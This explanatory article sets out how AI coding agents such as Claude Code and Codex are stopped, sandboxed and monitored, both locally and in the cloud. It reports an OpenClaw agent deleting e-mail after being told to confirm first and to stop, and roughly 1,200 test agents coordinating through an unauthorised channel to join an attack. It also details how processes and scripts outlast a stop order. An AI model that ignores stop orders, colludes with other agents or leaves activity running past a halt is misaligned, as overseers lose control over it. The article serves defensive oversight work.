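# How AI agents that write and run code are stopped and monitored

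## The parts of an agent and what it means to stop or monitor one

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next action. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which the reader can ignore, a coding agent's bad command may already have deleted a folder or changed a live website by the time anyone reads it. People who use these agents therefore need a way to halt them and a record of what they did.

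An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. On its own, the model can only take in and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Most of what a person has to stop is outside the model. In Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

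### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test (a short program that checks whether a larger one behaves correctly). Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this job into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step after receiving the result of the previous one, rather than following a list written in advance.

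*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex's harness runs the model in a loop. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the agent's working folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which runs inference to produce its next output. Often that output is a tool call, a request for one action such as running the test suite. The harness then runs the command, adds the printed result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model instead outputs a plain message to the user, for example that the tests now pass, and control returns to the developer. Everything from the request to that message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

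The model has no direct access to the project's files. A command affects them only if the harness runs it, so the harness is the natural place for a stop or a check. The harness, rather than the model, also holds the unfinished task between requests. Codex sends the full conversation with each request, so the server does not need to store earlier ones.

An order to stop that the user types into the chat is therefore only more text for the prompt. In Claude Code, if the user sends a message while a command is running, the model normally receives it only after the command finishes. If the user presses Esc, the harness itself cancels the running tool call. Typed instructions can also be lost when a conversation grows too long for the model. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may not survive. A developer therefore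 can't rely on an early instruction such as "ask me before you touch the database" to remain in effect throughout a long session.

### Where the parts run

In the most common arrangement, the harness and the commands run on the developer's laptop, while the model runs on the servers of the company that built it. Codex works this way by default and sends a request over the internet for every round of inference. The company can refuse further requests, but that does not end a program already running on the laptop. The developer can end that program but does not control the servers.

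In a fully local agent, the model also runs on the user's own machine. Codex allows this because users can point its harness at any server that follows the same request format. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as independent of any particular model. With a local model, no outside company can stop the agent by refusing to run the model.

A cloud agent's harness and commands run on a remote machine instead of the developer's laptop. According to Anthropic's *Web quickstart*, Claude copies the project from the code-hosting site GitHub into an isolated virtual machine, makes its changes there, and sends back a separate branch of the code for the developer to review. Closing the laptop doesn't affect a cloud session, but it suspends a local session's harness and programs until the laptop wakes.

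Users can confuse sessions that run in a data centre with those that run on a local computer. Anthropic's Remote Control feature lets a developer steer a session on their home laptop from a phone or browser, so a session on the screen may be running in either place. Anyone who wants to stop it has to know where it is running.

Even on one machine, the same restrictions do not apply to every part of an agent. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

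### What outlasts the model's last output

Suppose that, while fixing the test, the agent started a development server, scheduled an hourly check on the project, handed a search to a second agent, logged in to a test database with a stored password and edited four files. If the developer then cuts off the model, the results of each action can remain.

The server is a program that keeps running without further inference. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that Claude Code can leave a command running in the background while the model does something else, and that it automatically moves most commands there when they exceed their time limit. In a local interactive terminal session, background commands have no time limit. They end when the user exits Claude Code but continue if the user moves the session to the background.

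The hourly check is a scheduled job. A Claude Code session can hold up to fifty of these, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks*, and they run only while the session is open. Closing the session stops them, but reopening it restores most of those that have not expired, so a developer who returns the next day to inspect a stopped agent may restart its jobs. Recurring jobs are deleted automatically after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. Jobs scheduled in the cloud do not depend on the session and, according to Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks*, run even when the user's computer is off.

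Other agents include subagents and background sessions. A subagent works on a delegated piece of the task inside the session that started it. A background session is a complete conversation of its own. Anthropic's *Agent view* explains that a separate supervisor program runs it, so it keeps working when the user detaches from it or closes the window. The stop command ends its work, as does shutting down the computer.

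The stored password is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets the agent act on another system. It works until it expires or someone cancels it, and until then any program that has read it can keep using it.

Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the developer can reverse the four edits the agent has already made. If the agent changed a file through a command, there may be no copy, because Claude Code saves one only for files that the agent has also opened with its editing tools. The developer also can't use these copies to reverse anything the agent did to a remote system, such as a database or a live website.

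Stopping the model, stopping the harness, stopping the programs and removing the access are therefore four separate acts. Stopping the model prevents new tool calls, but the server in the example keeps running. Stopping the harness prevents further tool calls from being carried out, but a program it started may keep running. To end that program, the operating system can signal each of its processes to quit. None of these steps invalidates the password, which works until someone revokes it at the database. If someone revokes only the password, the agent keeps running, but the database refuses each attempt to connect.

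One button may perform several of these acts. Exiting Claude Code ends the harness and its background commands. On macOS and Linux, this includes commands that had detached themselves from the window. Users can't assume that other products do the same. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools.

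Residual activity is anything the agent started that continues after the stop order. Time to halt is the time from the stop order to the last action by the agent or by anything it started. For the agent in the example, time to halt continues until the server, the hourly check and the second agent have all stopped, even if text stopped appearing on the screen earlier.

### Pausing, stopping, cutting off and undoing

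A pause suspends an agent so that someone can inspect it and let it resume. A stop ends the agent's activity, shuts down the programs it started, and revokes its access. A pause is better when nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong, because the agent's work isn't lost if the alarm was false. But a paused agent still has everything it needs to continue, and a pause can easily end by itself, as when a laptop wakes from sleep and its programs resume.

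When an agent loses access, it is still running but can no longer reach some system, because someone revoked a credential or the network failed. The agent may then wait, give up or look for another route, so loss of access limits harm but doesn't show that the agent has stopped.

No form of stopping an agent undoes the changes it has already made. Undoing them is separate repair work, and a stop can add to that work if it interrupts steps that belong together. For example, an agent stopped halfway through renaming a function across a project leaves code that does not run.

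People use the trace, a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results, to find out what needs repair. Claude Code writes its trace as a text file on the machine where the session runs. A blocking monitor is a person, rule or model that checks an action before the harness carries it out. An after-the-fact monitor reads the trace after the action has happened, so it can limit further damage but cannot prevent the initial damage.

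### Whether anyone is there to press stop

All of this requires a person who notices and acts, and whether there is one depends largely on how the agent's makers designed it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies their levels to the failing test.

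| Level | User's role | The failing test | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer repairs the code; the agent suggests lines on request | Full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Developer and agent divide the job | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which behaviour the developer wants | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
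| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for a password or for consent to a risky step | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone to the end | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent can still sit at a low level if its harness makes it consult the user before each action. In Claude Code, the user can make this choice by pressing Shift+Tab to switch modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, so the user has roughly the approver's role. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. Auto mode is not purely level 5, because the user can still interrupt, but it doesn't require anyone to watch.

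The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for stopping. If the approver is away, a level 4 agent stops at the first action that needs consent. A level 5 agent doesn't pause for consent, so someone has to decide to use the off-switch. However, people who approve many requests from a level 4 agent begin to approve them without reading. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the level's open problems.

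Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents. A subagent's consultant or approver may be the agent that started it, so a design can fit the description of level 3 or 4 at every link in a chain of agents even if a human is present only at the first.

Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate risk inside companies and traces them back to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 agents, including only those at level 2 or above, and records emergency stops and monitoring for each one.

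### Interruptibility, and what has changed since 2023

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) was an early statement by a developer that agents need a way to be stopped. It lists interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, among its practices and calls it crude but "a critical backstop". The paper recommends that a user always be able to start an orderly shutdown of the whole agent or of one category of its actions, for instance by revoking a financial credential. The agent should not be able to block or tamper with the attempt, and the requirement should extend to every agent it starts.

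OpenAI also considered what should happen when someone turns off an agent partway through a task, such as after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. Its paper proposes having the agent prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two invited people that the meeting may not take place. OpenAI acknowledges that this gets harder as tasks grow longer, and that a proper fallback might itself need an agent to carry it out. It also allows for exceptions to shutdown, since turning off an agent that is helping in a medical emergency could do more harm than leaving it on.

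When the user cannot or will not act, the paper suggests that the deployer, who put the agent to work, or the operator of the data centre where it runs could act instead. It also suggests automatic shutdown when warning signs pass a threshold, like the circuit breakers that suspend trading on stock exchanges, and time-outs that halt an agent until a person has reviewed and reauthorised it.

These provisions were secondary in a scheme built around a user with a switch, but longer unattended runs have made them central. Anthropic recommends its background-session screen for independent tasks that Claude can work on without the user watching every step. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal. A September 2026 update to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* announced that cloud sessions were generally available to most paying customers. In each case the user may be asleep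 or busy when something goes wrong, and the time to halt then includes the hours before anyone looks. Some harness rules already account for this. For example, Claude Code applies a time limit to background commands in unattended sessions, but not in local sessions that a person works in.

The number of agents working together has grown, along with the hours they run. The 2023 paper describes an agent and the helpers it started, which an operator could stop by following the chain down from the first agent. According to Homeland Security News Wire's account of an investigation by the non-profit METR, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised board during internal security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents linked in this way have no common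 parent to pass on a stop order, so anyone who wants to stop them must first find out which agents are taking part.

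## Stopping an agent on a local machine

When a coding agent runs on a laptop, the owner can reach nearly everything a stop has to cover, including the harness, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The amount of work depends largely on which actions the owner allowed the agent to take without asking, and which files and networks the owner allowed its commands to reach.

### What the agent may do without asking

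Claude Code has six permission modes. The first two columns of the table are based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* as it stood in September 2026. The last column is an inference about what each mode means when the user is away.

| Mode | Actions that need no approval | If the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Waits at the first edit or command that needs approval |
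| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as copying and moving | Keeps changing files in the project, but waits at other commands |
| Plan | Reading files, and exploratory commands that a classifier approves | Waits for the user to approve the plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to a classifier's checks | Keeps working |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved in advance | Keeps working, while the harness refuses everything else |
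| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Keeps working |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by November 2026 accept edits mode let the agent delete files inside the project folder, as well as edit them, without a prompt.

A permission prompt in Claude Code never expires, so an agent in manual mode waits at the first unanswered prompt until someone responds. But users can set multiple-choice questions from the model to close after one, five or ten minutes, Anthropic said in October 2026, and the agent then continues without an answer.

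In September 2026, new terminal sessions started in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans but still started in manual mode on Enterprise. By November auto mode was the default on every plan, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been rejecting only 3% of permission requests. Scripted runs start in manual mode unless their author chooses otherwise. Because nobody is at the keyboard to approve actions, the harness then refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule has already approved it.

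According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex's sandbox mode sets what a command can technically reach, and its approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval. Under the `on-request` policy, as OpenAI described it in May 2026, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it, so an unattended agent waits only when it needs to leave the sandbox. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all. The user answers the requests by default, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent can answer eligible ones instead.

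Users can also set limits in the chat, for example "don't push", which tells the agent not to send its changes to the shared copy of the code. Claude Code's auto mode treats this as a reason to block matching actions, but the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, so the limit can disappear when the harness summarises a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness keeps in a settings file and applies in every mode, including bypass. However, a deny rule matches the command as written, so a rule against `git push` could miss a script that contains the command. Blocking the script's push as well requires a limit on the running program.

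### What the sandbox confines

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on each program as it runs, so they hold even when a command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* points out. Any programs that the command starts inherit the same limits.

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in May 2026, the agent runs without network access by default, and on a local machine the sandbox typically confines it to the current project folder. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, according to Anthropic, and users could turn it on with the `/sandbox` command. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. If it can't start on another system, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the user has chosen a setting that makes the program exit instead.

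When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. In the June 2026 version, they could read almost the entire computer, including the files where developers keep cloud passwords and login keys, unless the user blocked those folders. Commands can't connect to any network address at first, and each new one needs approval.

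The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and local helper programs that connect the agent to other software run with the user's full access. If a shell command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. The user decides in manual mode and the classifier decides in auto mode, but in bypass mode the command runs again without a prompt. A user who has approved every command that begins with `curl`, a common download tool, has also approved running those commands again outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns off these retries.

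OpenAI's rules for its own staff are stricter than either product's defaults. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company permits only read-only and project-folder sandboxes, blocks network destinations it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A sandbox leaves fewer places to check for activity that continues after an agent is stopped, since a command that can't write outside the project folder can't add itself to the programs that start at the next login. But a sandbox doesn't stop the processes inside it, so a web server running there continues until someone stops the server.

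### Interrupting the agent

Different keys and commands in Claude Code stop different things. Anthropic listed the keys in the table in May 2026, and its November documentation covers the `/tasks` menu.

| Key or command | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Esc | The current response or tool call | Background commands |
| Ctrl+C | The current input or response | Background commands |
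| Ctrl+B | Nothing; it moves the running command to the background | That command |
| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, pressed twice within three seconds | All background subagents in the session | Background commands from the main conversation |
| `/tasks` | The background command that the user selects | Everything else |
| Ctrl+D | The session and its background commands | Programs that another service started |

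In Claude Code, a user who types "stop" during a long shell command can press Ctrl+Enter to send the message immediately, but this moves the command to the background, where it keeps running while the model processes the message. According to Anthropic in November 2026, if earlier messages are waiting in the queue when the user presses Esc, Claude Code sends them immediately and the agent starts working again. The user can prevent this by pressing the up arrow first to take those messages back.

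Claude Code stops background commands in unattended sessions after 30 minutes by default, or after 10 minutes in some scripted runs. It then informs the model, which can restart the command with a longer time limit. The limit clears up forgotten programs, but it doesn't prevent an agent from continuing a task the user wants to end.

### The OpenClaw e-mail case

In February 2026 the agent OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's e-mail in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had no way within reach to stop the agent except by instant message, and the deletions continued after she ordered it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running.

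A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows Yue telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes, or running programs, on the machine. Dataconomy reports that she lost more than 200 e-mails. All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, which are first-hand evidence of what she did but leave the cause less certain.

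She attributed the missing confirmation step to context compaction, the summarising of long conversations that can also remove a typed limit in Claude Code. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought her main inbox was too large for the agent and triggered compaction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Compaction is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was responsible.

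The failure of Yue's stop messages is a separate problem. The OECD incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) attributes the loss of her emails to an agent that ignored her commands, but the entry's summary is AI-generated. The model may have received the messages and continued to output deletion commands, or the messages may have waited in a queue while a command already running deleted the emails. Both would have looked the same on Yue's phone.

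She ended the deletions at the computer without needing to know which it was. When she killed the processes, the operating system ended the running programs regardless of what the model would have output next. A message asking an agent to stop works only if it reaches the model and the model then stops requesting actions, but a stop enforced outside the model depends on neither condition. Anyone who leaves an agent running at home therefore needs a way to enforce a stop remotely, such as by logging in to the computer from a phone. Revoking the agent's access at the e-mail provider would also cut it off from the inbox, but the agent would keep running.

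### How the operating system ends a program

Yue's remedy was to kill everything, which works but also ends programs unrelated to the agent. Stopping programs more selectively requires knowing something about how the operating system tracks them. On macOS and Linux, each running program is a process with its own number. When the harness runs a command, the harness is the parent process and the command is its child. The child can start children of its own, so a single tool call may create several processes.

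To end a process, a user or another program sends it a signal through the operating system. The three that matter most are:

- **Interrupt (SIGINT)**, which Ctrl+C normally sends. A program can respond however its authors chose, or not at all.
- **Terminate (SIGTERM)**, which the `kill` command sends unless told otherwise. A program can use it to save its work and close its files before exiting, but it can also ignore the signal.
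- **Kill (SIGKILL)**, which `kill -9` sends. The operating system removes the process immediately, and the program has no chance to respond.

A user can also suspend a process. GNU's *Job Control Basics*, part of the manual for the Bash command line, explains that Ctrl+Z suspends the program in the foreground and returns control to the user, who can then kill the program, or resume it with `fg` or `bg`.

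A child process can keep running after its parent ends, because the operating system assigns it to another process. Closing a terminal window usually ends the programs inside it, but only because the system sends them a hangup signal. Programs can ignore that signal, and the `setsid` command detaches a program from the terminal so that the signal never reaches it. Developers use these methods to keep servers running after they log out, and an agent's commands can use them too.

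The kill signal can therefore leave more processes running than a normal exit would. If a user sends `kill -9` to Claude Code's harness, the harness stops before it can end its background commands, and a web server it started may keep running without its parent process.

Operating systems offer several ways to end a whole family at once:

- **Process groups.** The system can send one signal to every process in a group. This handles ordinary children, but a program that has detached itself with `setsid` is in a new group and escapes.
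- **Containers.** A container gives a set of programs its own isolated view of the system. On Linux, when the container's first process ends, the system kills all the others inside it, including detached ones. The `docker stop` command sends a terminate signal first and, by default, a kill signal ten seconds later.
- **Control groups.** Linux can also keep a register of processes that new children join automatically. Detaching from the terminal doesn't remove a process from the register, so an administrator can kill every member with one instruction.

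Agent tools use these mechanisms to different degrees. The stop command in Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*, a set of tools for agents, ends a job and its child processes. In Claude Code on macOS and Linux, stopping a command through `/tasks` also ends processes that detached themselves from it. On Linux, Claude Code can also put an agent's commands in a control group, but it does this to cap their memory use.

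None of these methods stops a program that the agent asked another service to start. For example, if the agent adds a job to the system's scheduler, the scheduler becomes the parent process of each run, so ending the agent's process and its descendants doesn't affect the job.

### A stop from start to finish

Suppose a user is running Claude Code on a Linux laptop in auto mode with the sandbox off. The agent has started a web server as a background command. It has also added a line to the user's schedule in cron, the standard scheduler, that runs the script `sync.sh` every 15 minutes to copy the project to a remote machine. At 14:10 the user notices something odd and interrupts the agent.

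| Time | What happens | What is still active |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent starts the web server on port 3000 | Agent, server |
| 14:02 | The agent adds the sync job to cron | Agent, server, schedule |
| 14:10 | The user presses Esc during a test run, and the harness cancels the tests | Server, schedule |
| 14:12 | The user stops the server through `/tasks`, then runs `lsof -i :3000`, which lists any program using that port and now prints nothing | Schedule |
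| 14:13 | The user exits Claude Code with Ctrl+D | Schedule |
| 14:15 | Cron starts `sync.sh` on time | Schedule, one sync run |
| 14:17 | The user deletes the line with `crontab -e` and checks with `crontab -l` that it has gone | One sync run |
| 14:18 | The user finds the script and its copying program with `ps -eo pid,pgid,args`, which shows both in process group 5210, and ends them with `kill -TERM -- -5210` | Nothing on the laptop |
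| 14:30 | The next sync is due, and a second look at the process list shows that it has not started | Nothing on the laptop |

The time to halt is eight minutes, although the model produced nothing after 14:10. A user who trusted the screen would have walked away at 14:13, and the laptop would have kept sending copies of the project every 15 minutes. A practice stop would reveal leftover activity like this before an emergency.

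The user edits the schedule before ending the sync run because cron could otherwise start another run in between. Likewise, if a supervisor restarts a program automatically, the user has to disable the supervisor before ending the program. At 14:18 the user signals the whole group because ending only the script could leave its copying program running. The files that reached the remote machine at 14:15 are still there, and so is the login key that the script used. The user has to revoke the key separately.

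The sandbox would have blocked the agent's attempt to add a cron job at 14:02, because cron keeps its schedules outside the project folder. Any second attempt outside the sandbox would have gone to the classifier. The job has more freedom than the agent's own commands would have in a sandbox, because cron starts the script itself and the limits on the agent's shell commands do not apply to it.

### Half-finished work and checkpoints

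Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. If a program is rewriting a file when the kill signal arrives, the file may contain only part of the new version. Well-designed programs avoid this by writing the new version to a temporary file, then replacing the old file with it in a single step. Git, the version-control tool that most coding agents work with, creates a lock file while it updates its records. Killing Git during an update can leave the lock file in place and block further Git commands until the user deletes the file.

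Interrupted database migrations are harder to repair. A migration changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column, copying data into it and then removing the old one. If it stops after the second step, the old and new versions of the application may both malfunction. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can group most such changes into a single transaction and undo them all if the connection breaks. MySQL saves each structural change as it happens, so someone has to work out how far the migration got.

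For these reasons, people usually send the terminate signal, wait a few seconds, and send the kill signal only if the program is still running. The wait is worthwhile when the main risk is a damaged file. It makes much less sense when the program itself is doing the damage, as in Yue's inbox, where more e-mail could be lost every second. Suspending the program is sometimes a good compromise, because it prevents the next action but keeps the program's state. But suspending only the harness leaves its child processes running, and a suspended migration can keep parts of the database locked for everyone else.

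Checkpoints make stopping an agent less disruptive by letting the user return files to an earlier state. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each message from the user. The user can press Esc twice with an empty input box, or type `/rewind`, to open a list of checkpoints and restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

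This schedule suits a developer who sends a message every few minutes. An agent that works for three hours on a single message has only one checkpoint, at the beginning, so rewinding removes the good edits along with the bad ones. Regular Git commits, each of which saves a version of the project, give the developer more points to return to.

Checkpoints miss changes made through commands such as `sed -i` (Anthropic, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, May 2026). They also miss most edits by subagents, so rewinding after a stop may restore the main agent's files but leave a subagent's changes to the same project in place. Claude Code also skips files that are links to other files, though it warns the user when it does. Anthropic recommends Git for reversing subagents' edits and for any history that has to last. The user can recover a deleted e-mail or database row only from a backup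 or from the service that held it.

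## Stopping agents in the cloud

The owner of a laptop can, as a last resort, stop an agent by killing every process on the machine. Nobody can do the same in the cloud, where the model may run on one company's servers, the harness in a container on another's, and a script the agent wrote on a third machine that the agent rented. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them, so there is "no single plug to pull". An administrator has to cut the agent off at several points, because cutting it off at only one leaves something running.

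### Five places to cut an agent off

| Cut-off point | What the administrator does | What it ends | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Cancels the key that the harness uses to reach the model | New tool calls | Scripts and servers already running |
| Job queue or scheduler | Suspends it | New tasks and scheduled runs | Tasks that have already started |
| Container or virtual machine | Shuts it down | Every process inside it | Programs on other machines, and automatic replacements |
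| Credentials | Revokes them | Access to the systems that accept them, wherever the request comes from | Work that needs no credential, and any other credentials the agent holds |
| Outgoing network | Blocks connections out of the machine | Calls to outside systems, including a remote model | Scripts that the agent placed elsewhere |

Cutting off inference is often the quickest of the five methods, since it may take only one change to an account. But the harness can still carry out a tool call that it received just before the block. Some harnesses also switch to a second model provider when the first one fails, so the administrator has to block both.

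A job queue holds tasks until a worker program is free to take them. Many queues keep each task until the worker reports that it has finished. If an administrator kills the worker first, the queue offers the task to another worker. By default, Amazon's queue service does this 30 seconds after the first worker took the task, unless that worker has extended the limit. The administrator should therefore suspend the queue before killing the workers.

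Network blocks also have gaps. In many systems, a new rule stops new connections but may leave existing ones open, so a script can keep using a connection it already has. Administrators also tend to exempt DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, because many programs fail without it. A script can send small amounts of data out through those lookups.

### Containers that come back

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers in units called pods and spreads them across machines. When an administrator deletes a pod, Kubernetes sends its processes the terminate signal, waits for a grace period of 30 seconds by default, and then sends the kill signal. A script that ignores the first signal can keep running until the grace period ends, and the developer can set a longer period. Deleting the pod with the `--now` option shortens the wait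 to one second.

Deleting a pod with `--force` and a grace period of zero is riskier than deleting it normally, because Kubernetes removes the pod from its records immediately, without confirming that its processes have ended. They may keep running on the machine after the pod has disappeared from the administrator's list.

Kubernetes is designed mainly to keep programs running, which makes them harder to stop. By default, it restarts a container whenever the main process exits, with delays that grow to five minutes after repeated failures. Deleting the whole pod may not work either, because most long-running pods belong to a Deployment, a standing instruction to keep a certain number of copies running. Kubernetes replaces any copy that disappears. To stop them all, the administrator sets the number of copies to zero. Some companies use a tool that continually restores a saved configuration,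 and they have to suspend it first or it will change the number back.

Suspending a scheduled job in Kubernetes prevents future runs but doesn't end a run in progress. When someone lifts the suspension, Kubernetes may immediately start a missed run, so the administrator should delete any unwanted schedule before resuming normal work.

### Credentials already issued, and the 900 calls

Suppose an agent has written a script that copies customer records out of a company's cloud storage. The script makes 20 calls a minute, using a temporary credential that is valid for another 45 minutes. An administrator notices and cuts off the agent's access to the model. The script doesn't need the model, so it keeps running until the credential expires and can make up to 20 × 45 = 900 more calls. If the administrator instead revokes the script's access to the storage after three minutes, it makes about 60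 more.

Cutting off inference does not affect a running script or its access to storage. The number of further calls is the script's call rate multiplied by the time until the script ends, its credential expires or the storage service rejects the calls, whichever comes first.

How the refusal works depends on the cloud provider. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program usually gets access by taking on a role, a named set of permissions, and receiving a temporary credential. The credential remains formally valid until it expires, but AWS checks the permissions behind it at each request, and an administrator can change those permissions at any time. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* describes these credentials as impossible to revoke before they expire, and AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes them as revocable, but the difference is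 mostly one of wording.

According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, a button in the administrator's console does this for a whole role. The button attaches a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds into the future, because the rule takes time to reach all of its systems and a program might obtain a new credential in the meantime. In the example, the agent makes another ten calls in 30 seconds.

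The button has three important limits:

- It affects everyone who is using the role, and AWS warns that they can lose unsaved work.
- It doesn't affect credentials that a program obtains after the cut-off. Cloud machines commonly fetch new ones automatically, so a script that can do the same is back at work within a minute. To prevent this, the administrator can attach a denial with no cut-off time, which blocks the role until someone removes it.
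- It doesn't affect long-term keys. If the script has already used its access to create one, the administrator has to find and cancel that key separately.

The person on call also needs permission to change the role's rules, or the button won't work for them.

Credentials that expire sooner reduce the damage an agent can do when nobody reacts. Credentials for a role last one hour by default and can last up to 12, according to the AWS security blog. An agent making 20 calls a minute can make 1,200 calls with a new one-hour credential and 14,400 with a 12-hour one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry only limits an agent if it can't renew its credentials without someone's approval.

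The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Nine hundred requests to read the same file may be harmless, while a single call can delete a database or start a new virtual machine that keeps running after the credential stops working.

### An order of action

For a cloud agent that is doing harm through its access to other systems, a reasonable order is:

1. Revoke the credentials it is using, and block the route by which it gets new ones.
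2. Block outgoing connections from its containers and machines.
3. Cut off inference, and suspend the queues and schedules that could start new tasks.
4. Save the evidence.
5. Set any Deployments to zero copies, shut down the remaining containers and machines, then search for anything the agent started elsewhere.

Revoking credentials comes first because it works even if nobody knows where the script is running. Shutting down the script's container could be faster. In the example, a script that ignored the terminate signal would have 30 seconds left, enough time for ten calls. But the administrator would have to know which container to shut down, and shutting it down could destroy the record of what happened.

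The network block follows revocation immediately because it stops traffic that uses a credential nobody has found yet. It usually also cuts off inference if the agent's model is remote. Revocation is still needed to stop AWS requests that arrive over connections the block left open.

There is a good case for blocking inference first. If the agent loses one credential while the model is still running, the harness adds the "access denied" error to the next prompt, and the model may respond with commands that search for another credential. Blocking inference first might take 15 seconds, enough time for five more calls in the example. That delay is worth accepting if the agent can reach many other credentials, but not if each call destroys something that nobody can restore. A team can avoid this choice by putting the first three steps into one tested script beforehand.

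#### When to keep the machine

An isolated machine is worth keeping until investigators know what went wrong. Its memory may hold the latest prompt, credentials in readable form, and scripts that the agent never saved to disk. Shutting the machine down erases the memory, and terminating an AWS virtual machine also deletes its main disk by default. A snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, preserves the files but not the memory. Copying the memory requires a separate tool, which administrators usually have to install in advance.

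In Kubernetes, an administrator can separate one pod from its Deployment by changing the label that the Deployment uses to identify its pods. The pod keeps running, and the administrator can apply a network block to the new label. But Kubernetes starts a replacement with the old label and no block, so the administrator should set the number of copies to zero right after changing the label. Doing so before the label change would delete the original pod and the evidence in it.

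Isolation doesn't stop the processes inside the machine, which can still delete their own files, so the administrator should promptly suspend the machine or copy its disk. If the isolation fails, for example because the agent is still reaching other containers on the same hardware, the administrator should destroy the machine at once and accept the loss of evidence. The administrator should also destroy it at once if the logs already record everything on it.

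### Stopping one agent or all of them

A company that runs dozens of agents can stop one without cutting off other agents or employees only if that agent has its own identity, meaning its own account or credential. Many companies don't set up their agents this way. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* describes an agent that pays a vendor twice using a real employee or system login, so security tools register an authorised user doing an authorised task. Revoking an employee's login to stop the agent also locks out the employee. If 40 agents share one key, cancelling it stops all 40, and the logs don't show which agent made a particular call.

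Sherlock recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with only the permissions its task requires. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, also quoted by IT Brew, advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and assign an identity to each workload. An administrator can then use the cloud provider's existing controls to cut off a single agent.

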